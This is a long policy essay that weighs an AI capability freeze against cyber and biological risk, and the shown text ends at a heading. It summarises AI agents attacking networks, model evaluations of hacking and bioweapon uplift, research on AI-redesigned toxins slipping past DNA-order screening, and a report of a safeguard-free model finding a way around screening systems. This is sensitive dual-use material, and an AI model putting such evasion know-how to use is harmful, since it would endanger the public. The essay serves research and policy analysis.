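Google's Mandiant tracks how long after a fix is released attackers begin exploiting the vulnerability. *The find-fix asymmetry* (2026), a personal web page that compiles these figures, gives an average of 63 days for 2018 and 2019, 44 for 2020, 32 for 2021 and 2022, and 5 for 2023. The average fell to −1 in 2024, and Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* estimates −7 for 2025. A negative number means that, on average, attackers began before the fix was released.

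Fixes can still be useful when the average is negative. Suppose attackers exploit nine flaws three days after the fix and a tenth flaw 97 days before it. The average is −7 days, yet anyone who installed fixes within two days would have been safe from nine of the ten attacks. Even when some attackers exploit a flaw before the fix is released, others may start only afterwards. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that in 2025 at least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint before the fix, and three more did so afterwards.

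*The find-fix asymmetry* compares Mandiant's figures with those of Edgescan, a company that looks for flaws in its customers' systems. In Edgescan's data, organisations took about 48 to 76 days on average to fix serious flaws in their web applications, and this hardly changed over the years. On these figures, attackers became faster than defenders in about 2020, well before AI agents could write exploits. The comparison is rough because Mandiant counts only exploited flaws, while Edgescan counts serious flaws whether or not anyone attacked them. Owners may fix flaws faster when they hear of attacks.

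Attackers could also move quickly before the big jump in AI hacking skill in April 2026. Moses, who heads information security at Amazon Integrated Security, reported that groups linked to China tried to exploit a flaw called React2Shell within hours of its publication in December 2025. Under a freeze, defenders would therefore still have to act faster than attackers, which many were already failing to do.

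How far defenders lag behind attackers depends on the type of system. In July 2026 the security company Searchlight Cyber found a serious flaw in WordPress, the most widely used program for running websites. WordPress installed the fix automatically on a large share of sites as soon as it was ready, but millions remained vulnerable. Searchlight Cyber withheld its full description over the weekend to give those sites more time to update, until other people published working exploits.

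The figures below measure different things, so they give only a rough idea of the range.

| System | How the fix arrives | How long it takes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox | Automatically, when the user restarts the browser | Median of 19 days from public fix to release | Xiao and colleagues |
| Windows computers on Microsoft's Autopatch service | Automatically, in stages | 7 days to reach 90% of devices; forced restart on day 11 | Xiao and colleagues |
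| WordPress sites | Automatically on many sites | Many at once; millions later or never | Searchlight Cyber |
| Web applications | The owner's staff change them | About 48 to 76 days for serious flaws | *The find-fix asymmetry* |
| PHP 8.2 and later | The web host or owner installs it | Well under 1% of all PHP installations in 12 hours | *Reputation Radar #17* |
| PHP 8.1 and earlier | No official fix | Never, unless the owner moves to a newer version | Poireault |

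Software makers can shorten these times when they control the updates. Mozilla recently moved small Firefox releases from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule. Amazon argues that attackers no longer wait the 7 or 30 days that organisations usually allow for fixing critical flaws in internet-facing systems, and that organisations should now set these deadlines in hours. The US government's cybersecurity agency gave federal bodies three days to deal with the PHP flaws.

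Installing fixes quickly is also risky. Axios points out that staff often have to test a fix before installing it, because a bad one can crash the system, and that many fixes require downtime. A company that installs every update within an hour will eventually install one that stops its own business, as the CrowdStrike update did for many companies in 2024. AI could help by testing fixes on a copy of the system. A freeze would give companies time to learn how far they can trust such tests, but a new policy on restarts might achieve as much without one.

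### Hospitals, factories and unsupported devices

Xiao and colleagues say that published flaws have done the most harm to systems that are slow or difficult to update, such as industrial equipment, medical devices and small internet-connected devices. Their owners may have to wait for planned maintenance or for an update that only the manufacturer can supply. Some have promised customers that the system will never stop. A hospital cannot simply restart a machine that is keeping a patient alive, and a chemical plant may shut down for maintenance only once a year.

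Most victims of the WannaCry attack in 2017 could have installed a fix in time but had not. Microsoft published the fix, for a flaw in Windows, in March, and in April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked an exploit for the flaw. On 12 May, 59 days after the fix, WannaCry began to spread by itself from computer to computer, encrypting people's files and demanding payment. It reached organisations all over the world, including many English hospitals, which had to cancel thousands of appointments. Some victims still used Windows XP, which Microsoft had stopped supporting in 2014, and Microsoft gave them an emergency fix only after the attack had begun. The spread slowed on the first day mainly because a researcher accidentally triggered an off switch in the program.

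Almost two months was not enough time for the hospitals to install the fix. Today someone could have an exploit on the day a fix is released, without waiting for a leak. A model that could write one in minutes instead of hours would make little further difference to a hospital that needs months to install fixes. For such organisations, most of the harm from faster exploits has already happened, and a freeze would not reverse it.

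Finding more flaws also makes things worse for organisations that are slow to install fixes, even if defenders find all of the flaws. Suppose a machine's maker releases ten fixes a month and a hospital installs them every three months. Each fix waits six weeks on average, so at any time the machine has about 15 unfixed flaws that the maker has already revealed. If the maker uses AI to find and fix three times as many flaws, that number rises to 45, and the hospital would have to install fixes every month to get back to 15. The large repair effort that a freeze might allow would therefore increase the danger at first for anyone who is slow to install the fixes.

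A one-year freeze would also be short compared with how long this equipment stays in use. A plant that stops once a year would get one chance to install fixes, and a hospital might not yet have the budget to replace an old scanner. Within months, both could separate such machines from the internet and from office computers, so that an attacker has to get through a newer system first. Maintainers can also reduce flaws in new products. Xiao and colleagues recommend rewriting critical components in languages such as Rust, which rule out many common programming mistakes, but this takes years and would not protect devices already in use.

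### Catching intruders after they get in

If an attacker gets in before the owner installs a fix, the owner can still limit the damage by noticing quickly. SecurityWeek reports that the median intrusion went unnoticed for 14 days in 2025, compared with 146 days in 2015. Most of that improvement came before modern AI, and the median has risen slightly since 2023, when it was 10 days. In 52% of cases the organisation discovered the breach itself, and in 34% somebody outside told it.

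Fourteen days is far too long against an attacker who can take over a network in 5 to 144 minutes, as in the PaperCut campaign. Some intruders also target unmonitored devices. Google Cloud describes spy groups that break into routers and remote-access devices, which usually cannot run the monitoring software that protects ordinary computers.

AI can help organisations detect intrusions sooner, as Hugging Face's own agents did in the 2026 incident. But Hugging Face is an AI company with skilled staff, and a single success there is weak evidence of how a school or a water company would do.

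Attackers' AI agents sometimes make detection easier. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, could study one campaign in detail because an agent had accidentally put its operator's whole working directory on the internet. The directory contained passwords for online services, lists of targets and records of the attacks.

The operator, based in China, had assigned a DeepSeek model to find and attack targets. In May 2026 the model found 84 installations of one program. Only one was vulnerable, and it lacked the settings the exploit needed. The model then compared ten types of product and picked another. It sampled about 100 of its 25,209 installations in China and found three with the vulnerable version. That product's exploit also failed, because it needed a form that anyone could fill in, and the forms the model found required a login. Working by hand, the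 operator stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems.

Unit 42 considers this a narrow failure because the same agent would have succeeded against targets with weaker settings. That seems right, and the PaperCut agents succeeded at scale four months later. But two ordinary, free precautions stopped the agents in the May campaign, even though the software was out of date.

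Amazon has also learned from requests that attackers' agents sent to its decoys from 3 October to 5 November 2026. Criminals were running the agents with ARTEX, a free tool intended for security testing. Moses reports that the requests included the agents' operating memory, which gave defenders a rare view of the criminals' campaigns. These cases may give too favourable an impression, because careful attackers do not leave their files on the internet or let their agents send operating memory to a decoy.

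### What happens when AI attacks and AI defends

Some researchers argue that frontier AI inherently favours attackers, because an attacker's agent can fail hundreds of times with little consequence and move on to the next target, while one bad change by a defender's agent can shut down a hospital's records. The PaperCut campaign fits this argument well, since the agents continued with other targets when the firewall stopped them at one.

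*Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) tested the argument in a contest. In each of 23 matches, two teams received identical computers with security flaws. Each team had one AI agent to protect its own computer and another to attack the opponent's, and all the agents used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. A match lasted 15 minutes, and teams lost points if their services stopped working.

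The result depends on what counts as a successful defence:

| Outcome | Share of the 46 teams |
|---|---|
| Attacking agent got into the opponent's machine | 28.3% |
| Defending agent fixed at least one flaw | 54.3% |
| Fixed at least one flaw and kept all services running | 23.9% |
| Did both and kept every intruder out | 15.2% |

Defence looks clearly easier than attack if fixing one flaw counts as success. But fewer than half of the teams that fixed a flaw also kept their services fully available, and by that standard attackers and defenders did about equally well. By the strictest standard, attackers were ahead by 13 teams to 7, though with so few teams this could easily be due to chance. The study therefore gives no good evidence that AI favours attackers, but it cannot rule out that they have a fairly large advantage.

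The contest also differed from real life in ways that helped each side. The defending agents had full access to the machines they protected, while the attacking agents had only an address. But the defenders had no time to prepare, whereas real organisations can set up monitoring and test their fixes months before an attack. Both sides' agents were rather weak, and in the most common result neither side captured anything. Present models are much stronger at attack. They may also be much better at making repairs without breaking anything, which was the defenders' main difficulty. Alias Robotics, one lead researcher's company, develops the agent software used in the contest, and the study recommends that defenders adopt such tools.

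Most tests of attack skill leave out the defender. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that the model completed The Last Ones, the simulated company network, in three of ten attempts. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended systems by itself once it had access to the network. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system, because the simulated network had no active defenders.

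Even a small chance of discovery at each step could greatly reduce the success rate of such a long attack. If each of the 32 steps in The Last Ones carried a 5% chance (an invented figure) that somebody would notice the attacker and throw them out, a model that would otherwise complete every step would finish only about one attack in five. The model might do better by working slowly and quietly, but that would take more time and money, and a test without defenders cannot measure how much more. Such a test also cannot show whether defenders would react within minutes or ignore the alarm because they get hundreds of false ones every day.

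There is also little evidence about industrial systems. Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, AISI's simulation of an industrial site, but it got stuck in the ordinary office computers on the way to the machinery. The test therefore shows almost nothing about whether it could have tampered with the machinery itself.

AISI said in April that it would build networks with active monitoring, software that detects attacks on individual machines, and a response during an attack. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on Zero Energy, the network with stronger security controls, so good settings alone now seem less likely to stop the best models. Results from fully defended networks would be more useful during a freeze than now, because a hospital or a power company could act on them before a stronger model made them out of date.

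## How much do existing models help someone make a biological weapon?

Existing AI models answer practical virology questions better than most virologists. But in the largest laboratory trial so far, which used models from mid-2025, beginners with AI were no more likely to finish the work than beginners with only the internet. No comparable trial of late-2026 models seems to exist, so a freeze in December 2026 would hold biological risk at a level nobody has measured directly. That level is probably higher than the trial suggests, because newer models make fewer mistakes.

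### Which stages models help with

An attacker would have to plan the attack, get the starting material, do the laboratory work, produce enough of the agent and release it. Failure at any stage stops the attack, so a model that helps a lot with planning may add little danger if the attacker cannot get the material.

In June 2026, Anthropic tested how much a version of Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards helped at each stage of a biological attack. Five teams, each with a biologist, an operations expert and a skilled AI user, planned a biological catastrophe on paper. They reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, with the most on release and the least on acquisition and production. All five plans had critical gaps.

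The teams' ratings are weak evidence about release because nobody could test the advice being rated. Laboratory work seems to be the only stage that researchers have studied by having people do it.

### Scores on expert questions

The best-known test of biological knowledge is the Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. It has 322 questions about practical laboratory work, many about why an experiment went wrong. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on questions from their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. Later models score higher.

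| Who took the test | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Novices with the internet | 5.1% | *LLM Novice Uplift* |
| Experts, on average | 22.1% | Anthropic |
| Novices with the internet and AI models | 27.7% | *LLM Novice Uplift* |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 52% | SecureBio |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 57% | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | 58% | Anthropic |

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on several sets of biology tasks that can be completed at a computer. Across all the tests, AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On the virology test, novices with AI scored above the expert average. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 outscored every expert who had taken that test.

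Anthropic's virology scores hardly changed between April and September 2026, although hacking skill rose a lot that year. By this measure, a freeze in April would have left models with about as much virology knowledge as a freeze in September. But biological ability may have improved in ways the test does not measure.

### Written plans by trained biologists

Writing a complete laboratory plan is closer to real work than answering questions is. In a trial that Anthropic reported in April 2026, biologists with PhDs but no background in weapons wrote plans for making a virus from synthetic DNA. The procedure is already published but difficult even for experts. Graders checked each plan for 18 mistakes, any one of which would guarantee failure.

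The 12 biologists who used Mythos Preview made 4.3 of these fatal mistakes on average. Ten who used Claude Opus 4.6 made 6.6, and ten who had used the older Opus 4.5 in an earlier trial made 5.6. Biologists with only the internet did significantly worse than the Mythos Preview group. No plan was complete, and even the best had two fatal mistakes. The groups were small, and the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over an extra day, which may explain why the older model seemed to do better than Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview also wrote five plans by itself, which averaged 4.0 fatal mistakes, so the biologists seem to have added little.

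Anthropic also asks experts to develop dangerous scenarios with each model and rate its help from 0 to 4. Mythos Preview got a median rating of 2, which means it saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields. In September Anthropic reported the same median from biology experts for Mythos 5.1. Those who had also tried Mythos 5 rated Mythos 5.1 no higher.

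Models may help more when a competent biologist moves into an unfamiliar field. Anthropic tested this with a defensive task, protecting a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. In June, two of the three teams of general biologists beat all three teams with plant-disease specialists. The teams took 16 hours to do work that graders estimated would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. In September, the teams with specialists did slightly better, but graders could not reliably tell which teams those were. With so few teams, the difference between June and September could easily be chance.

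Anthropic judges its models against two levels of danger. A model reaches the lower level if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic is not certain that its models have reached this level, but it applies safeguards as if they had. A model reaches the higher level if it can replace the scarce experts a well-resourced team would need to develop new weapons. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 falls short of this because it rarely produces new ideas, gives over-optimistic plans and makes mistakes that only an expert would catch. OpenAI similarly rated GPT-6 Astra "High" for biological and chemical risk, one level below the top, according to Notebookcheck.

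If these judgements are right, a freeze in December 2026 would come after models may have become useful for making known weapons, but before they could replace the experts needed for new ones. However, the companies are assessing their own products, and it is getting harder to judge how far models are from replacing those experts. In June, Anthropic called its decision on new weapons "much less clear" than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

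MCNAIR, an outside reviewer of the September assessment, noted that it depends heavily on exercises with human participants. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees that the November model, Mythos 5.2, is only modestly better and remains below the higher level, but complains that Anthropic has not explained what result would have put it above that level. Without a stated limit, a freeze agreement could not simply adopt the company's threshold as its ceiling.

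### The laboratory trial with beginners

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. From June to August 2025, they could attend 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory. They had safety training, but nobody taught them the techniques. They used a harmless virus to work on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence.

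The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%).

The AI group did better on some smaller measures. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, although this difference could be due to chance. Of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, 21 were reached by a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A value below 1 would mean that AI made success less likely.

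The trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the central tasks. Because fewer did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its results do make it unlikely that mid-2025 models helped beginners a great deal with laboratory work. Participants did not acquire dangerous material, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one project, so the trial gives no evidence about those steps.

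### Why high scores did not lead to success

Experts write the test questions in technical language and include the relevant details, but a beginner in the lab may not know which details matter or notice that an answer is wrong. In the trial, 40% of the AI group never gave a model a picture of their work. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone than by reading instructions.

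Many participants also failed because the models gave them bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the trial's chat records and laboratory notebooks. One task began with choosing the right pieces of DNA from a set. By the original count, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had chosen correctly, but only 12 of them finished the task, so the other 44 appeared to have failed for lack of practical skill.

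According to the notebooks, however, many people had requested wrong pieces along with the right ones, and 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt. Four more used the wrong method. That left only 29 with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. This was also the only task that the internet group completed more often than the group with AI.

If all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have finished the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who chose correctly may also have been more skilled. Those who finished would still have had to complete the other tasks. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes and cope better with poorly written questions. The trial therefore probably understates what a late-2026 model could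 do for a beginner, though nobody knows by how much.

GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends repeating such trials every six months and says that they could overestimate or underestimate real-world effects. Even a much larger effect in the laboratory might not raise the overall risk proportionally. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double if a future trial showed fivefold uplift.

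A freeze would keep the results of these trials current for longer. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026, by which time developers had released better models.

### Is practical skill still the main barrier?

Much of the skill in a laboratory is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. Those who think tacit knowledge still protects society can point out that about 94% of participants in the trial failed to finish the central tasks, even with an equipped laboratory and weeks of practice. Anthropic similarly said of its April trial that a large gap would remain between a perfect written plan and carrying it out.

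Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that this view treats very different skills as one. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without, and can learn to follow a whole procedure in weeks to months. Diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented takes years of experience. But they believe the simplest route to misuse requires only basic skills, which many people have. US universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related fields in 2022.

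The trial offers some support for both sides. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be much harder. But few people completed the whole sequence. The 39 sessions totaled 156 hours, or about four weeks of full-time work. By Jia and colleagues' estimates, that may be too little time to learn a long procedure, so the low completion rate does not show how a determined person would do after a year.

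Lack of practical skill seems to be a weaker barrier than the trial's main result suggests, but it is still a barrier. Beginners can learn manual techniques without AI. They have more trouble judging whether a plan is sound and working out why it failed, and the latest models still make errors in these tasks that a beginner would probably miss. In Anthropic's tests, users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors. If AI capability were frozen at its present level, models might therefore help trained people more than beginners.

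*Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases, which Anthropic disclosed in September, in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported weapons development. The users included state-backed research groups, according to *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026). Leong's title goes further than Gounder's description, because the same research can often serve medicine as well as weapons. There is very little evidence on how much AI helps such people in a laboratory, and GovAI wants researchers to start testing ways to measure this help.

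### Could uplift grow while models stand still?

People could get more from a frozen model by learning to use it better. Participants in the 2025 trial had only four hours of training with AI. Anthropic found that better prompts and tools partly fix Mythos 5.1's weaknesses, but that gaps in its ideas and knowledge remain even after persistent effort. Practice would probably bring some gains, which would then level off. It may also help less with newer models, since they respond better to clumsy questions.

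Feedback from experiments could matter more. Digital Watch's *OpenAI’s GPT-5 shows a breakthrough in wet lab biology* reports that OpenAI and the biosecurity company Red Queen Bio used GPT-5 to suggest improvements to a laboratory procedure over several rounds of real experiments. A skilled group could do the same with a frozen model for as long as it had money and materials. Mythos 5.1 also did better on a computer-based design task when it could read reports of earlier attempts.

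Automation could replace some manual skill. GPT-5.5 outperformed the median expert on a set of SecureBio tasks that includes writing instructions for a liquid-handling robot. A freeze on AI models would not stop such robots from getting cheaper. A robot might spare a beginner some handling errors, but it would not obtain restricted material or detect a mistake in the plan. Hong and colleagues expect that simpler interfaces and links to automated equipment could make AI more useful than it was in their trial.

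Access could also widen without any technical progress. The developers' trials used closed models with some or all safeguards removed, so ordinary customers would get less help than the trials measured. That difference would disappear once an open-weight model became equally capable.

### Biological design tools

Some biological design tools predict a protein's shape, and others suggest new sequences that might fold into a given shape or perform a given function. Researchers use these tools to design drugs and vaccines. The same tools could help someone make a known toxin or pathogen more harmful, or redesign a dangerous protein so that software that screens DNA orders might miss it.

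These tools mainly help people who already know what they want to design. Their results are predictions, so someone still has to make the design and test it in a laboratory. This makes the tools more useful to an expert group than to a beginner who cannot grow cells.

General models are making biological design tools easier to use. SecureBio tested whether AI agents could plan and carry out nine tasks with tools such as AlphaFold 3. GPT-5.5 showed a strong understanding of the tools and did about as well as other leading models, although it refused so many tasks that this result is uncertain.

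General models can also do some of the design work themselves. Anthropic compared Mythos 5.1 with 57 people from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology. Both the model and the people had to predict how well RNA sequences would work in an experiment and then design better ones. On average the model beat at least three quarters of the people at design and 90% at prediction. Anthropic treats this as an early sign of the ability to design dangerous sequences, though designing those would take much more than success on this one task.

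A freeze that covered only general frontier models would let developers keep improving specialised tools, and the frozen models could help them. In another of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 had 24 hours and a single AI chip to train a protein model on public data. It then used that model to predict which altered versions of a harmless virus's shell would assemble. When it worked from one large public protein database, Mythos 5.1 scored higher than any other Claude model in the test.

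Public data may not be enough for the best tools, however. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) reports that the drug-design company Isomorphic Labs attributed large gains to private data and unpublished methods. Boltz, another developer, has agreements to train models on private data from Pfizer. NTI thinks this trend could concentrate the strongest abilities in well-funded companies. If so, the best tools would spread more slowly than general models, and companies could limit access by guarding their data.

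A freeze could cover design tools too, but a limit based on the computing used in training would probably miss many of them, because a specialised tool can be far smaller than a frontier chatbot. Regulators would have to define the dangerous abilities or the sensitive data instead. A ban on all progress in protein design would be simpler to write, but it would hold back the vaccines and treatments people would need in an outbreak.

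## Can screening of DNA orders close the gap?

Screening software now catches most AI-redesigned versions of known dangerous proteins. But an attacker may not need a redesigned protein, because many suppliers of synthetic DNA screen poorly or not at all. In one test, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped pieces of the 1918 influenza virus to an organisation that did not exist. A freeze that covered biological design tools could help the developers of screening software catch up, but it would not make any supplier use the software.

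### How suppliers check an order

A laboratory that needs a piece of DNA usually sends a supplier the sequence, written in the letters A, C, G and T. Each letter stands for one nucleotide, the basic unit of DNA. The supplier makes the molecule and posts it to the laboratory.

A supplier that screens orders first uses software to compare each sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* explains that the software compares both the DNA letters and the protein they encode. The protein comparison matters because many different DNA sequences can encode the same protein. According to *Beyond sequence similarity*, the usual method is to flag an order if its closest match in a large database is a known "sequence of concern", and to clear it otherwise. This method also flags some harmless genes only because they come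 from a regulated organism.

The supplier should also check that the customer is who they claim to be, that their institution exists, and that the stated research makes sense. A vaccine researcher at a known university may have a good reason to order a gene from a dangerous virus. If the software flags an order or these checks raise doubts about the customer, a member of staff reviews the case and may ask for an explanation, refuse the order or report it to the authorities.

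Checking the DNA sequence is cheap. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), which staff of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio wrote for the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, says free software can screen thousands of DNA letters per second. Checking customers has been the expensive part. The paper cites a study in which a human reviewer cost $14.04 per customer, while an AI-assisted check cost $1.18 and was at least as accurate. A gene typically costs $70 to $210, so the AI-assisted check would add less than 2% to the bill. Existing models can do this work, so a freeze would not delay it.

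### Why DNA suppliers are a point of control

Someone who wants to build a virus from its published sequence needs physical DNA, and nearly everyone buys it from a company. Before shipping anything, the company learns who the customer is and what they want to make. Writing an exploit, by contrast, requires only a computer, a model and a copy of the target program, so no supplier sees the work or has to approve it. The finished exploit is just text, which anyone can copy for free.

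Price is no longer a barrier to misusing synthetic DNA. When microbiologists built the poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002, the work cost $300,000. According to IFP, the same genetic material now costs less than $1,000.

Sentinel Bio and its research partners assessed more than 200 other points where someone might stop an attacker, from pipettes to biosafety cabinets (ventilated enclosures for handling dangerous microbes), and found none as promising as screening DNA orders. Most laboratory supplies have innocent uses, so a seller can't infer a buyer's intentions from an order, and many have everyday substitutes. Gene-length DNA is hard to make well, so only about 200 companies sell it. About 33% of them are in China, 25% in the United States and 11% in the EU. Sentinel Bio funds screening projects, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the basic reasoning seems sound.

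It is much harder to say how many attacks screening has prevented. IFP knows of no case in which anyone used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon. In Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*, James Diggans of the DNA maker Twist Bioscience said that "close to zero" people have tried to produce malicious proteins. Screening is a precaution against a rare event, so suppliers cannot judge it by counting the attackers they catch.

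### Can AI-redesigned proteins get past the software?

Screening software looks for similarity to known threats, so a dangerous protein with an unfamiliar sequence might get through. In 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, tested this with his colleague Bruce Wittmann and the protein designer David Baker. They used AI to produce alternative sequences for ricin, a poison found in castor beans, and had four DNA synthesis companies screen them. The Tech (2025) reports that nearly all the potentially harmful sequences passed. When the three presented the work at a workshop that October, the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council warned them that they probably did not want to distribute their paper.

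Wittmann and colleagues published the full study in *Science* two years later. They generated about 76,000 variants of 72 harmful proteins, including ricin, botulinum toxin and proteins that help viruses infect people. Each variant had a different sequence from the original, but the researchers had reason to think it might fold into a similar shape. The screening software flagged nearly all of the original proteins but missed many of the variants. After the developers patched the software, it still missed about 3% of the variants.

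An attacker's chance of success with any one variant would be lower than 3%, because some variants that pass screening would not work. The team worked only on computers and made none of the proteins, and a protein can have the right predicted shape but still not function.

Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in a laboratory in *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, using harmless proteins in place of dangerous ones. The redesigned proteins had predicted structures similar to the originals but did not necessarily keep their activity. The researchers concluded that the design tools could not yet reliably rewrite a protein so that it both worked and escaped detection. Testing the designs also took a lot of time, skill and money, which an attacker would also need.

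These results are reassuring about the tools the researchers used, but the laboratory test covered only a few proteins, and IFP dates the design tools in the *Science* study to about 2023. Newer tools may do better, and nobody seems to have published a similar laboratory test of tools from late 2026.

### Can the software recognise short pieces?

A customer can also order a gene in pieces and join them later, and a short piece gives the software less to compare. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) tested whether the four patched tools could still recognise redesigned proteins from fragments. Horvitz was again the senior researcher.

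The researchers took 5,505 sequences of concern, most of them AI redesigns, and cut the DNA for each into overlapping pieces of 25 to 200 nucleotides, which gave about 700,000 pieces. They prepared about 170,000 more from 1,036 harmless sequences to measure false alarms. They submitted all the pieces of a sequence as one order and counted the sequence as caught if the software flagged at least one piece.

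To take account of both kinds of error, they scored each tool with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of dangerous sequences the tool flags, and FN is the number it misses. TN is the number of harmless sequences it clears, and FP is the number it flags by mistake. A perfect tool scores 1, and a tool that flags sequences at random scores about 0. In a test with 100 dangerous and 100 harmless sequences, a tool that classified 90 of each correctly would score 0.8, and one that classified 75 of each correctly would score 0.5.

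Without modification, two of the four tools did about as well on pieces of roughly 50 nucleotides as on whole genes. The third missed many dangerous pieces, and the fourth raised too many false alarms, though the developers of both had newer versions that did better. Scores at 50 nucleotides ranged from about 0.5 to 0.8. At the time, US guidance called for suppliers to recognise pieces of 200 nucleotides, and recommended 50 from October 2026.

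Cutting up a redesigned gene is therefore not an easy way past the better tools. But Wittmann and colleagues used only redesigns that at least three of the four tools had caught as whole genes, so the study provides little evidence about the designs that had already escaped. They also put all the pieces in one order, and a supplier that received only some of them would have fewer chances to notice. Several of the researchers work for companies that make or use such software, though they reported the weak results along with the good ones.

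False alarms matter more in daily business than in this test, because almost all real orders are harmless, while the test had five dangerous sequences for every harmless one. If a supplier received 10,000 harmless orders a month and its software wrongly flagged 10% of them, staff would have to review 1,000 orders, and might never find one from an attacker. At 1% they would review 100. A supplier whose software flags too many orders may end up approving them without proper review, or lose customers to a competitor that screens less strictly.

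### Could screeners finish the job if design tools stopped improving?

If design tools stopped improving, developers of screening software could probably learn to detect most of what those tools can produce. They could generate more variants with the same tools, see which ones passed screening, and patch the software again. The *Science* study was one round of this work. As long as design tools keep improving, each new tool may require another round.

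The similarity method also seems good enough to catch what present design tools can produce. Wittmann and colleagues found that the software flagged pieces less often the less they resembled the natural protein, but they think today's tools largely can't produce designs different enough to make the method useless. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, which describes a free automated system, predicts that screening may keep credible pandemic agents out of most people's reach for many years, but that advances in protein design will gradually make it less effective. A freeze on design tools would prevent that loss for as long as the freeze lasted.

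A freeze on general frontier models alone would not be enough, because developers could go on improving the specialised tools. It would still have some value, since general AI agents also cause problems for screeners. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a version of the model without safeguards that found a way past certain screening systems, though the method would be inconvenient in practice. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, an update from Sentinel Bio, warn that many screening procedures may need further patches because of such agents. During a freeze, screeners would at least have a fixed set of agents to test against.

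Patching may never fully solve the problem of short pieces. Shorter pieces are more likely to also occur in harmless sequences. Software can predict how the protein encoded by a long sequence folds and compare its shape with those of known toxins, but this does not work for a short piece on its own. Wittmann and colleagues say nobody knows whether 50 nucleotides contain enough information to identify a heavily altered dangerous protein. A screener would probably need to look at the rest of the order, other orders and the customer.

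Laboratory methods would also keep improving during an AI freeze. Monrad and colleagues report that screening only gene-length orders is no longer enough, because new techniques can assemble genomes from short pieces. A rule about training AI models would do little to slow these advances in chemistry and biology.

Screeners' longer-term worry is dangerous sequences that resemble nothing in the databases. In April 2025 a report from the US National Academies said that AI tools could not design a virus from scratch. That September researchers published the first working virus genomes written by AI, for viruses that infect only bacteria. IFP notes that some were different enough from known viruses to count as new species, but *ADAPT*, a proposal for a programme to detect AI-designed threats, points out that they were still similar enough to the natural virus they were modelled on for existing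 software to recognise them.

The proposed answer is function-based screening, in which software predicts what a sequence would do instead of checking what it resembles. Early versions exist, but Wittmann and colleagues say none is ready for use on real orders. The prediction models it needs are closely related to the models that design proteins, so a freeze strict enough to stop progress in design might also hold back screening. That would be a reasonable trade while the freeze lasted, because current software handles current designs fairly well, but it would leave screeners less prepared when the freeze ended.

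### What happened when testers placed real orders

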